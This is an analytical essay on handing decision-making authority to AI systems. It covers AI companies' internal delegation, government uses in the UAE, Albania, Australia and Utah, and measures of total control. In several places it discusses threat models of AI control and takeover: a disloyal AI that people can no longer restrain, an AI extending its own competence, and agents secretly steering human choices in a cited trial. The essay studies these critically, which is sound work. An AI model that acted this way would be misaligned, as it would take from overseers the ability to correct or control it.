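Kokotajlo uses the example of a nonprofit board choosing a chief executive to explain why trustworthiness isn't enough. One candidate might lie to the board, push rivals off it and eventually make himself impossible to dismiss. Another would never do this and would obey every order, but has a different philosophy and is more willing to take risks. The board could safely give her authority and still regret hiring her when the organisation ended up doing things it never intended to do. An honest, obedient AI with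 slightly different long-term goals would present the same problem.

He can imagine good reasons for handing over trust. For example, two countries in an arms race might doubt each other's promises but trust an AI built to enforce their treaty. He expects the people in charge of AI programmes to get the timing wrong, handing over trust while it is still too dangerous and then continuing to make decisions themselves long after their involvement has become a hindrance. But he isn't confident about this, because a board might sensibly want a loyal executive and still not let her decide everything.

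A commenter found both notions imprecise. All of a company's employees could destroy it if they acted together, yet its board spends little time watching them. The working class could in principle expropriate the shareholders, but it would be odd to say that the shareholders had handed it their trust. The commenter also worried that someone could equivocate by arguing that handoff is inevitable, because AI systems running an economy could always take over if they all coordinated, and then treating a much riskier plan as inevitable too. The commenter suggested instead describing how much oversight there is, what checks and balances apply, and whether one AI or many competing ones hold the power.

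Kokotajlo liked the analogy. He was dissatisfied with his own terms and asked for alternatives, but he denied that the terms were unfalsifiable. The proposed measures seem better for comparing degrees of trust. For instance, a measure of concentration would give different results for ten thousand copies of one model and ten thousand employees. But the measures could miss a decision handoff. Safer-4's committee has the formal power to stop anything, so an inspector who listed only the available checks would find nothing wrong.

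### Delegation inside AI companies

AI companies may be the first organisations to delegate on a large scale to systems that can help build their own successors. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* separates a company's internal decisions (about research, safety and deployment) from external ones, such as its dealings with governments. Most of the discussion so far concerns internal decisions, though these may have effects well beyond the company.

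*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, defines *deferring* to AI systems as having them do virtually all the work of developing more capable and aligned successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. Deference is *full* when people trust the AI for everything and would be in trouble if it turned out to be seriously misaligned. It can also be partial or cover only certain tasks, as when people keep strategic decisions for themselves and have AI systems do the safety research. Redwood considers rushed deference hugely risky and would much prefer more time, but thinks it may be the best strategy available if there is no more time.

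Even under full deference in this plan, people would keep the long-run decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern the Earth. The AI would also remain *corrigible*, meaning that it would accept correction from some group of people or an institution they run. Bodin would call this a loan of authority, but people would have no independent means of taking it back, since full deference begins where they can no longer restrain a disloyal AI. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* predicts that AI systems might hand decisions back to people after a while. If they did so only because they chose to, people would regain authority without having kept any enforceable right to it.

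Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) warn in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that companies are already some way along this path. They work at Apollo Research, which studies AI systems that deceive or disobey. The organisation's *Apollo Update May 2026* defines handoff as people handing over significant decision-making power, but by November Pistillo and colleagues had broadened the term to cover carrying out and reviewing the work as well as making decisions about it. They consider handoff complete when AI agents develop their successors with no human direction, execution, review or authorisation. By Hobbes's test, the company would then stop being sovereign over its own research.

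People have already delegated much of the work itself to AI. Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic merges into its codebase. People review very little of what AI agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from these figures that people review at most one transcript in a million.

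Pistillo and colleagues have weaker evidence about decisions. Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February 2026. "Leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve, so the AI has wide discretion but people keep a veto. Their summary nevertheless treats the increase as a sign that high-level decisions are increasingly passing to AI. They also conclude that decision-making is the least advanced part of handoff, and that people still set overall directions and make the consequential go/no-go choices.

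One framework divides decision-making into *direction-setting*, or choosing what to investigate and which experiments to run, and *authorisation*, or approving steps where a mistake would be severe or hard to reverse. In one Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment and people contributed little except the direction. A proposed measure of agents' discretion is how much computing power they may spend on experiments without asking anyone. This is more informative than the share of code they write, since an agent could write every line of a program someone else had specified in detail.

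Companies also have a growing incentive to give up the veto. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with eight spent on research and two spent waiting for human approvals. Dropping the approvals would save a fifth of the time. If AI then cuts the research to one week, the project takes three weeks, and dropping the approvals would save two-thirds. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions are waiting for human input about 80 per cent of the time. An OpenAI employee known as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, finds it easy to oppose handoff in principle but thinks organisations end up giving more of themselves to AI whatever they set out to do.

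Pistillo and colleagues want companies to disclose which decisions they will never delegate. These might include whether to start a large training run, release a model, use it inside the company, or weaken the oversight of AI agents. Anthropic is considering a requirement that people review and approve "certain decisions", but has not specified which. Disclosing a list would not show whether people were really making the decisions on it. Pistillo and colleagues cite a recent trial in which people chose, 86 per cent of the time, the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. They therefore propose testing whether the executives who make the reserved decisions notice planted errors.

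## The fields of government and social life that authority can cover

An AI company could probably list the decisions it will never delegate on one page. A government's list would be much longer, because its officials decide things as different as speed limits, tax refunds and who may adopt a child. A usable list has to group these decisions, but Dahl's "scope", the set of things one party can get another to do, doesn't specify how.

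Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues group by kind of power: economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative, authoritative and physical. They trace how each kind flows between people, states, businesses and AI systems. That helps to explain how an AI might get its way, but it wouldn't help anyone draft a grant of authority, because economic power can build a bridge or swing an election. A grant has to state what its holder may decide about. Eight fields cover most of what governments and other institutions decide, and a single damp flat can involve them all:

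| Field | What someone has to decide about the flat |
|---|---|
| Making rules | How long landlords have to repair serious damp |
| Applying rules to cases | Whether the damp in this flat is serious |
| Enforcing decisions | Whether to fine the landlord, and how to collect the money |
| Using force | Whether officers may break the lock to get in |
| Allocating money and goods | How many inspectors to employ, and who gets a repair grant |
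| Running infrastructure | When to cut the power to a block with wet wiring |
| Shaping information | What tenants learn about their rights, and councillors about damp |
| Choosing aims | How much dry homes matter compared with low rents |

Some of this authority lies outside government. A private landlord decides who gets a flat, and a bank decides who can borrow the money to buy one. An AI system might also have a lot of authority in one row and none in another, so anyone who claims that AI controls housing in a city should be able to say which row they mean.

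### Why choosing aims differs from the rest

Choosing aims differs from the other fields that authority can cover, because people can check an aim only against a further aim. In the other fields, they can check the work against an aim they have already chosen. For example, a tribunal can use a rule about damp to check whether a housing inspector judged a flat correctly, and councillors can judge the rule by whether homes get drier.

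Suppose an AI predicts, with perfect accuracy, that cutting the motorway speed limit from 70 to 60 miles an hour would save 40 lives and add 30 million hours to drivers' journeys each year. That is 750,000 hours, or about 86 years, for each life saved. Even a perfect forecast can't settle whether a country should give up that much time, spread thinly over millions of people, to save one person.

The argument Mills reported for handing authority to AI relies on AI doing demonstrably better than people. Engineers can demonstrate this for self-driving cars because nearly everyone wants fewer crashes. But nobody could show that AI chooses aims better than people do without first assuming some aims to judge by.

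Robin Hanson's *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013) proposes a system of government that separates choosing aims from choosing policies. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and betting markets would pick the policies most likely to raise it. If an AI replaced the markets, people would have handed over nearly everything except the choice of aims, and they would have to define the measure very carefully. If it counted income and lifespan but not quiet, the AI might choose to build motorways beside people's homes.

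An AI might know people's aims better than they do. It could interview everyone, notice contradictions and predict what each person would want after a year's thought. Somebody would still have to decide whether to go by what people want now or what they would want after that year, whether children count, and what to do if 55 per cent mildly favour the lower limit and 45 per cent hate it. People also form their aims partly by arguing about them. A philosopher quoted in Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister* worries about a machine that governs by supplying the "right" answer and so prevents deliberation.

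The boundary is harder to maintain when a rule is vague. An inspector who decides how much damp counts as "serious" weighs the tenant's health against the landlord's costs, which is a small choice of aims. Anyone who delegates the application of a vague rule also delegates some choices of this kind. A society that reserved the choice of aims (the last row) for people would therefore also have to make its other grants of authority fairly specific.

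### Making rules: the United Arab Emirates

The UAE, a federation of seven monarchies, has announced a large role for AI in making rules. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which would use AI to track the effects of existing laws and suggest amendments. In September 2026 the cabinet gained an AI adviser, which is supposed to make cabinet decisions faster and more accurate (Al Amir, 2026, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*).

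The UAE's wider plan is to move half of the government's work within two years to *agentic* AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of tasks by themselves. ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) reports that more than 100 federal officials attended the August workshop that launched the plan's strategic part, which covers strategy, foresight and policy. An official summed up the approach as "Human leads, AI enables".

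It is unclear what the target of one half applies to. ANI, an Indian news agency, reports it as half of "operations, services, and tasks", while *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) gives it as half of "sectors, services and processes". Neither version measures authority. A ministry could automate nine steps of a procedure, leave the tenth to an official, and count as 90 per cent converted even if the tenth was the only step that involved a decision.

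In November the cabinet approved a strategy for the plan, along with FedAI, a platform through which government bodies can get AI models and share what they build. Its targets are to train 80,000 federal employees, halve the time operations take and improve the accuracy of government output by 90 per cent. The accuracy target means little unless somebody measures how accurate the output is now. In Dubai, officials were still choosing what to automate in October, when they launched a programme to assess hundreds of possible uses across 33 government bodies, as The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026) reports.

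Under a UAE federal decree-law announced in December 2026, AI systems may not take over the decision-making powers of government authorities, and a person must review the decisions, recommendations and procedures they generate (The National, *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government*, 2026). The law also covers transparency, cybersecurity and individual rights (Al Amir, *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*, 2026).

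An AI in the UAE may draft rules but not enact them, and the cabinet can reject its suggestions. The value of this review will depend on how much time reviewers get, and the strategy's goal is to halve the time everything takes. Few people remain in charge, and voters cannot remove the prime minister, who is the ruler of Dubai, so human control here involves little popular control.

### Awarding contracts: Albania

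In September 2025 Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, presented Diella as the world's first AI minister and promised that it would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". If it had received the authority he announced, it would have decided which companies get the state's money.

DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains, however, that the presidential decree appointing the cabinet left Diella out and made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons. The journalist Kayser-Bril wrote in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, for the research group AlgorithmWatch, that Diella was "not really part of the government".

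In practice, Diella was a chatbot that helped people use the government's online services. It had done this since January 2025 and was still doing so in February 2026, when an IT expert quoted in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) saw no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. Although Diella was the minister for awarding contracts, its work was in the field of information. Rama also announced 83 AI assistants, one for each member of parliament from his Socialist Party, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025). These would bring AI advice into lawmaking.

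*Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje* (24 Orë, 2026) reports that at a forum in Paris in November 2026, Rama was still aiming for AI to handle public procurement entirely. About a week later, he presented the new procurement system at home and said that technology would support every step but people would still make the decisions. He also said that the government was ready to start building the system, so it did not yet exist. The government's Media and Information Agency published his speech in *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*.

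Under the plan, Diella would collect the state's information on each bidder from more than 40 public registers. It would also supervise the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. This would give Diella considerable authority even if an official signed every contract. For example, if a specification for school laptops requires a battery life that only one manufacturer can offer, the specification decides the contest before anyone has bid. Rama's two November statements are compatible if the AI does all the preparation and people sign the contracts.

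The other difficulty is who controls Diella. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. The accusations are unproven, and Diella's own development is not among the suspect tenders. But the people who maintain the software could be bribed to make it favour a bidder, just as officials could be. Rama himself reported that the share of procurement procedures without open competition fell from 31 per cent in 2012 to 2.4 per cent in the latest full year, a fall that an AI minister did not cause.

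### Deciding cases and collecting debts: Australia and Utah

Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, is the best-known case of a government automating both a judgement and its enforcement. It used no AI in today's sense. In its central step, the welfare agency divided a person's annual income, as recorded by the tax office, by 26, the number of fortnights in a year. It then compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight while on benefits.

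Someone might have earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then honestly claimed unemployment benefit for six months with no income. The calculation assigned them A$1,000 of income every fortnight, even when they had earned nothing, and so produced a debt for benefits they had been entitled to. The agency demanded repayment, and the recipient had to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips from years earlier.

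People could overrule the system one case at a time. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in 2017 that an average did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, but it kept using averages to demand money from other people. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), he found that the department had claimed at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people, and called the affair a "massive failure of public administration".

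The law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight. The agency used an average instead, which in effect changed the law for hundreds of thousands of people without a vote in parliament. Officials presented the scheme as a better way to apply the existing rules. The software controlled none of this. Ministers and officials wanted the savings, and some officials had legal advice from 2014 that averaging did not fit the law.

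Utah has been far more careful with prescriptions. Prescribing is a small piece of public authority, because the law doesn't let patients buy certain medicines without a prescription. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

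On the 1978 scale of automation, this moves the AI from level 5, where a person must approve an action, to level 7, where the computer acts and then tells someone. After patient 100, the doctor can no longer prevent a mistake, and after patient 500, the doctor is also less able to notice one.

Those numbers can rule out frequent harm but not rare harm. If the AI seriously harmed 3 per cent of patients, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance that 100 patients in a row would be unharmed (0.97 to the power of 100). After 500 unharmed patients, the harm rate could still be up to about 0.6 per cent by the same reasoning. That may be acceptable for acne cream, but for a drug that can stop someone's heart, a regulator would want a much longer first stage, or one that ended only when the results were good enough.

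Infrastructure offers a private example with a stronger veto. In 2018 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* how Google had let an AI run the cooling in some of its data centres. Every five minutes the AI chose new settings, and the local control system checked them against limits the operators had set. The AI had authority only over the cooling plant, and the operators could take back control at any time. After some months, the energy savings averaged about 30 per cent.

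### Using force

For decades, navies have let machines fire without a separate order. An incoming missile may leave only seconds to respond, so the Phalanx gun on American warships can find, track and shoot at one by itself once the crew switches the gun to automatic. The crew can switch it off, but their main decision is when to switch it on, before they know what it will shoot at.

That authority is narrow, because it covers only objects flying fast towards the ship. Armed drones that circle until they find a target can have much broader authority. The UN's Panel of Experts on Libya reported in 2021 that forces there had used drones, including a Turkish model called the Kargu-2, that were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. Without that link, nobody can call the drone back. The panel did not establish that any of these drones had killed anybody while operating alone,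 so the case is better evidence of what someone was willing to field than of what the drones did.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot, and a commander might satisfy it by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target.

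No treaty specifically governs autonomous weapons, so for now each army decides how much authority to give its own. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draw up a text, but the governments left open whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

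### The fields Amodei has named

Amodei has named several fields in which AI should or might decide, and he has done so with very different degrees of commitment. Mills collected the remarks:

| Subject | What Amodei said | When | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-critical and safety-critical cases | "we really want to turn it over" to AI, once society has had time to adapt | February 2026 | Recommendation |
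| Defence | Democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first | February 2026 | Conditional |
| Research | AI systems will lead projects and give orders to people and other AI systems | November 2024 | Prediction |
| Distribution of resources | AI systems might share out wealth according to what they think worth rewarding in people, perhaps on the basis of human values | 2024 | One possible future |

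Mills presents all four as areas where Amodei thinks the best choice will be for people to step back. That fits the first row but overstates the last two, since someone can predict that AI will run laboratories, or imagine an economy that AI manages, without recommending either. The row on resources is still the most far-reaching, because an AI that decided what was worth rewarding in people would be choosing some of the society's aims as well as dividing its money.

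Mills also thinks people will often want to keep decisions for themselves, even where an AI would decide better. His reply to the Axios story put self-government above efficiency, which suggests he means the decisions that fall under making rules and choosing aims on the map. He would also slow or stop some automation for other reasons, including severe job disruption, which Castro mentions.

"Life-critical" describes how much is at stake rather than a field, and lives can be at stake in every row. A surgeon's next cut is life-critical, but so are a national lockdown in an epidemic, which is a rule, and the number of ambulances a city pays for. Suppose an AI could demonstrably time a lockdown better than any government. Amodei's remark about life-critical cases seems to imply that the AI should decide on the lockdown, while his remarks about legitimacy imply that parliament should. The second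 reading is more plausible, given how firmly he put the point about legitimacy in November. On that reading, he wants to turn over less than the phrase suggests, only individual life-and-death cases under rules that people have made.

### How authority over one field reaches into others

American states set their own drinking ages, and the Constitution gives them most of the authority over alcohol. In 1984 Congress used its authority over federal highway money to bring about a national minimum age of 21. It passed a law that withheld part of that money from any state with a lower limit, rather than ordering the states to raise it. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, sued and lost in the Supreme Court in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). By the end of 1988 every state had a limit of 21.

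An AI with authority over a budget could have the same kind of reach without intending it. Suppose the city council lets an AI move money between departments during the year, but gives it no authority over housing, and asks it to reduce what the city pays in compensation. Landlords must repair serious damp within 28 days of a complaint. A landlord who misses this deadline must pay £5,000 if an inspector visits, and the council uses part of that money to do the repair, which costs £2,000. Tenants make 3,000 justified complaints a year, and each inspector can visit 250 flats.

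Potholes cause many compensation claims and damp causes few, so the AI moves money from inspectors to road repairs:

| Inspectors | Chance of a visit | Expected fine for doing nothing | Cheaper for the landlord |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100 per cent | £5,000 | Repair |
| 5 | 42 per cent | £2,083 | Repair |
| 4 | 33 per cent | £1,667 | Do nothing |

If landlords know the odds and care only about money, the first seven cuts change nothing. The eighth in effect repeals the rule on damp, although the rule is formally still in force and no councillor has voted against it. The AI has also made a choice about aims by putting smooth roads ahead of dry homes.

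The accounts might not show this. When the city had twelve inspectors, landlords did their repairs and it collected no fines. With only four, the inspectors visit 1,000 flats where nobody has repaired anything and impose 1,000 fines, while 2,000 other flats stay damp. A councillor who looked only at the number of fines would conclude that the city had become tougher on bad landlords.

Real landlords are less calculating, so the change would be more gradual. The council could also reverse it by raising the fine to £6,500. With four inspectors, the expected cost of doing nothing would then be £2,167, and repairing would again be cheaper. Or the council could forbid the AI to cut the number of inspectors below five. Either remedy works only if somebody notices the problem and still has authority over fines or staffing.

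Almost every decision affects something outside its field, and if any effect counted, whoever set a city's bus timetable would have authority over the whole city. Authority is better described as reaching into another field when its holder can change the outcome there and the people who are supposed to decide can't readily change it back. South Dakota, for example, could have kept letting 19-year-olds buy beer, but it would have lost federal highway money every year.

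Information spreads in a similar way. The water AI could bring about a hosepipe ban by choosing one forecast out of three, even though only the council had the right to impose the ban. If the same AI supplied the figures on damp, fines and road repairs, the councillors would depend on it to learn what effects its budget had had.

Authority over infrastructure can reach even further, because so many other activities depend on it. Suppose a city gives an AI authority over network security, including the right to suspend any account that shows suspicious activity. On election night the returning officer logs in from an unfamiliar building and downloads thousands of records, and the AI suspends the account. This stops the count, even though the AI's mandate doesn't mention elections. If a technician has the right to restore the account and can do so in two minutes, the delay is minor. If only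 the AI can restore accounts, the count can't resume until it does.

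## What makes control partial or total

Control can be total in three senses. It is total in *breadth* when it covers every field, from housing to war. It is total in *depth* when the controller decides every detail within the fields it covers. It is total in *supremacy* when the controller has no superior who can overrule it and no rival who can stop it. The AI that suspends the returning officer's account has very little breadth, because its authority covers only network security, but it has supremacy over accounts on election night if nobody in the city can overrule or stop it.

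### Cases that separate breadth, depth and supremacy

A prison governor decides when the inmates get up, what they eat, where they work and who they can see. In *Asylums* (1961), the sociologist Erving Goffman called prisons and similar places "total institutions". But a judge can order the governor to release an inmate, and a minister can dismiss the governor.

For most of the Ottoman Empire's history, no court or parliament had authority over the sultan, but he left the marriages and inheritances of his Christian and Jewish subjects largely to their own religious courts. An air traffic controller tells pilots what height, heading and speed to fly, but has no say in what they do after landing. A finance ministry affects every department's work through the budget, but it rarely chooses a school's textbooks.

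| | Every field? | Every detail? | No superior or rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison governor, over inmates | Nearly | Nearly | No |
| Ottoman sultan, over subjects | No | No | Nearly, inside the empire |
| Air traffic controller, over pilots | No | Nearly | No |
| Finance ministry, over departments | Nearly | No | No |

An inmate could reasonably call the prison governor's control total, though a constitutional lawyer could reasonably disagree. Complaints about AI often take the inmate's view. Someone who lets an assistant plan her meals, answer her messages and choose her route to work has handed over many small decisions in several areas of her life, but she can still delete the assistant whenever she wants.

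Supremacy best fits the word "total", because whoever has it can usually decide how much breadth and depth to take. The sultan could have abolished the religious courts, at some risk of a revolt. A governor who started choosing what the inmates read would gain no power to overrule the minister. Williams means supremacy when he defines handover as giving an AI "ultimate control", and an AI could have that while leaving most of daily life alone.

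### Why a share of votes is not a share of control

An AI's share of decisions can be very different from its share of control, although people often use the first to describe the second. In a majority vote, for example, a voter with 49 per cent of the votes has no control over the outcome if a single opponent holds the other 51 per cent.

Suppose three cities share a reservoir and vote on how to use it. Northam has 49 votes and lets its AI cast them. Eastley has 26, Westbury has 25, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. Any two cities can pass a proposal, including Eastley and Westbury with exactly 51 votes, but no city can pass one alone. Northam's AI therefore has the same power as each of the other two cities, although it casts nearly twice as many votes as either.

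The American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed a way to measure this in *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work* (1965). A combination of voters wins if it can pass a proposal, and a voter in it is *critical* if it would lose without them. A voter's Banzhaf index is their share of the critical positions across all winning combinations. For the three cities, the winning combinations are the three pairs and all three together. Both members of each pair are critical, but nobody is critical when all three agree, because any two would win without the third. That makes six critical positions, two for each city.

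Now move votes from Westbury to Northam, one at a time:

| Votes (Northam, Eastley, Westbury) | Critical positions | Share of power |
|---|---|---|
| 49, 26, 25 | 2, 2, 2 | 33, 33 and 33 per cent |
| 50, 26, 24 | 3, 1, 1 | 60, 20 and 20 per cent |
| 51, 26, 23 | 4, 0, 0 | 100, 0 and 0 per cent |

When the AI gains two votes in a hundred, its share of the power rises from a third to all of it. Eastley's share falls from a third to nothing, even though it has the same number of votes as before.

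Banzhaf found a real case in Nassau County, New York, where six supervisors cast 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and 58 made a majority. Any two of the three largest voters could pass a measure. The other three supervisors could never change the result, even though one of them held 18 per cent of the votes, because all three together with one of the largest voters had at most 56 votes (31 + 21 + 2 + 2).

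The index treats every combination of voters as equally likely, but in real politics they seldom are. If Eastley and Westbury always vote together, Northam's 49 votes can never change the result. If both smaller cities also let AI vote for them and buy copies of the same model, the two copies may behave as one voter with 51 votes. An official who counted three separate systems on the board would think that control was well spread, even though Northam's system had lost all its power and the supplier of the other two might have gained it.

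The threshold for passing a proposal matters as well as the number of votes each city has. If a proposal needed 76 votes, all three cities would have to agree, so each could block any proposal but none could pass one alone. In a 1971 paper on collective decisions, the sociologist James Coleman distinguished the power to prevent action from the power to initiate it. An AI with a veto over every law would have great breadth, but it couldn't get a reservoir built unless the legislators wanted one too. It would be most powerful in a country where everyone was content with things as they were, or where it could trade its consent to one law for a change in another.

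### The singleton and the right to set one's own limits

Nick Bostrom's *What Is a Singleton?* (2006) defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy. It must also have effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

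The definition doesn't require the agency to be an AI, or to be cruel or intrusive. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine. A singleton needs some breadth of control but hardly any depth. An AI that ran one country down to the bus timetables would not be a singleton if neighbouring countries could invade and switch it off.

Lawyers have a related idea for bodies that govern less than a whole world. German jurists call it *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*, the authority to decide the limits of one's own authority. Arbitrators have a weak version of it. If a shipping company objects that its contract doesn't allow them to hear a dispute, they can rule on the objection themselves, but a court may later set their decision aside.

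In the European Union, two courts claim the final say on the limits of the Union's powers. The member states have given the Union power over some matters, such as trade, and kept others. The Union's Court of Justice holds that it alone can decide whether a Union institution has exceeded its powers. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has held since 1993 that Germany never gave the Union the right to extend its own powers, and that German judges can check whether it has done so. In May 2020 it ruled that the Court of Justice had itself exceeded its powers by approving a programme of bond purchases by the European Central Bank. The European Commission opened proceedings against Germany the following year and dropped them within months, after assurances from the German government, but neither court gave up its claim.

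So a society can go on for decades without establishing who is supreme, as long as nobody forces the issue.

Suppose a city's water AI receives authority over all water matters and the final say on what counts as one. In its first year it only runs the pumps, but in its second it rules that planning permission is a water matter because new homes need drains. The council still runs the buses, schools and parks.

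One could argue that the AI's control is already total. The council still decides some subjects only because the AI has not yet claimed them, and it would have nobody to appeal to if the AI did. On this view, the AI keeps to a few subjects out of habit and could take over the rest at any time.

But the council does decide where its buses run, and residents would notice if the AI took them over. A right to expand also works only if other people accept the AI's rulings. Planning officers might accept the ruling about drains because it makes some sense. If the AI declared that a murder trial was a water matter because the victim had drowned, the judge would probably carry on with the trial and the police would probably keep obeying the judge. The AI would then have a formal competence that it couldn't use.

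A narrow ruler that can decide its own limits is better described as supreme if its rulings on those limits are obeyed, though its control remains partial in breadth and depth until it expands. Only a disagreement would show whether they are obeyed. For example, if the council wants a housing estate that the AI has forbidden, the planning office has to choose whose ruling to follow. Until then, even the AI might not know which it would choose. The outcome is easier to predict if software issues the planning permits on the AI's instructions, because no officer has to be persuaded.

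### Alexander's five arrangements

Parekh lists the five arrangements in Scott Alexander's *Against Against Handover*, in order, as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Four of them borrow from human institutions. These institutions already differ on all three meanings of "total", though they are only a guide to the AI versions, whose designers could add any terms they liked.

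**Kemalist AI.** This term could describe two different arrangements, both drawn from the history of the Turkish republic that Kemal Atatürk founded in 1923. Atatürk ran a one-party state that replaced the Arabic script with a Latin alphabet and banned the fez. An AI on that model would have breadth, supremacy and, because it would regulate details such as dress, considerable depth. After his death, the Turkish army saw itself as the guardian of his secular principles. It overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980 and returned power to civilians within a few years each time. A guardian AI would leave ordinary politics to people and step in only when a government exceeded certain limits. It would have little breadth or depth, but it would be supreme, particularly if it also set those limits.

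If Anthropic's model Claude were president under a working constitution, it would have authority over most fields of government, but not supreme authority. The legislature could refuse it money, courts could strike down its orders, and voters could replace it. That would change if the ministries, the police and the court clerks also ran on Claude, because the bodies meant to check the president would then depend on copies of the same model.

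**Parliament of Angels.** An assembly of AI systems may be supreme even though no single member is. The word "angels" suggests that the members are good, but good rulers would still need to vote if they disagreed about aims, such as how much quiet to give up for faster roads. Banzhaf's method of measuring voting power applies directly here. Five hundred angels that are copies of one model may amount to one voter, and their parliament would then differ little from a single ruler.

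**Night Watchman.** Political philosophers call a government a "night-watchman state" if it only protects people against violence, theft and fraud and enforces their contracts. Robert Nozick defended such a state in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). An AI watchman would have a narrow remit, but it would need more force than anyone else, or the strongest gang could ignore it. The remit may be hard to keep narrow. If the watchman has to stop anyone from building a rival AI, it must monitor what is running in every large data centre and decide which research is dangerous. That would involve it in science, industry and private communications, and its right to judge what counts as a threat is close to a right to set its own limits.

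**God.** This is the only one of the five with no institution attached, just the one-line prompt. The AI has complete breadth and no superior, and it can control as much or as little detail as it likes. If it prevented wars and otherwise left people alone, it would look exactly like the night watchman to the people living under it. But people would have set the watchman's limits, whereas the god could change its mind and do more.

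| | Breadth | Depth | Supremacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI, as guardian | Small | Small | Yes, when it steps in |
| President Claude | Large | Moderate | No, while other bodies can stop it |
| Parliament of Angels | Large | As the members choose | Possibly, for the assembly as a whole |
| Night Watchman | Small, but likely to grow | Small | Yes, over force |
| God | Complete | As it chooses | Yes |

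The five institutions don't fall in a single order from less control to more, although Parekh illustrates them as stops on a slider that starts with today's human control and ends at God. The watchman, at the fourth stop, controls far less of life than the president, at the second, but is much harder to overrule. Someone who mainly fears interference in daily life should therefore prefer the watchman, while someone who mainly fears a ruler nobody can stop should prefer the president.

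In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, the essayist Zhou (2026) objects more to the supremacy in Alexander's last arrangement than to its breadth. He argues that every person, group and AI is a coalition of wills competing for control, and that no settlement lets all of them win, so a permanent peace would have permanent losers, who would be right to reject it. He also thinks perfect alignment is impossible, because no complex mind is perfectly aligned even within itself. If so, people could never truthfully meet Alexander's condition that they first determine the AI to be fully aligned.

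As stated, the first argument is a little too broad, because it also applies to existing states, which impose one answer on people who disagree. A losing party usually accepts this because it may win the next election. Zhou's objection is strongest against a ruler who removes that chance, and weaker against President Claude, whom the losers could vote out.

Some people who expect the fifth arrangement do not want it either. A man who builds AI at one of the big companies told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other option once superintelligence existed. This attitude makes sense only if partial arrangements tend to collapse into total ones. Mowshowitz discusses a proposal to prevent that from Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI. Barak suggests keeping people in control by having AI monitor AI, and by keeping aligned systems far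 enough ahead that misaligned ones can never endanger the world. As Mowshowitz points out, this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

Europe's two courts show that a divided claim to final authority can last for more than thirty years. They are a weak precedent for AI, though, because neither court commands an army or could become ten times more capable than the other within months.

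### How authority moves in *AI 2040*

Alexander's titles describe where authority might end up but explain little about how it would get there. Teslo considers *AI 2040: Plan A* the most concrete account of a handover. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published this long scenario in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers believe that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow its development until the world is ready. Alexander praised the team in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), so a person can find the "God" arrangement attractive and still want a long delay before anyone builds such an AI.

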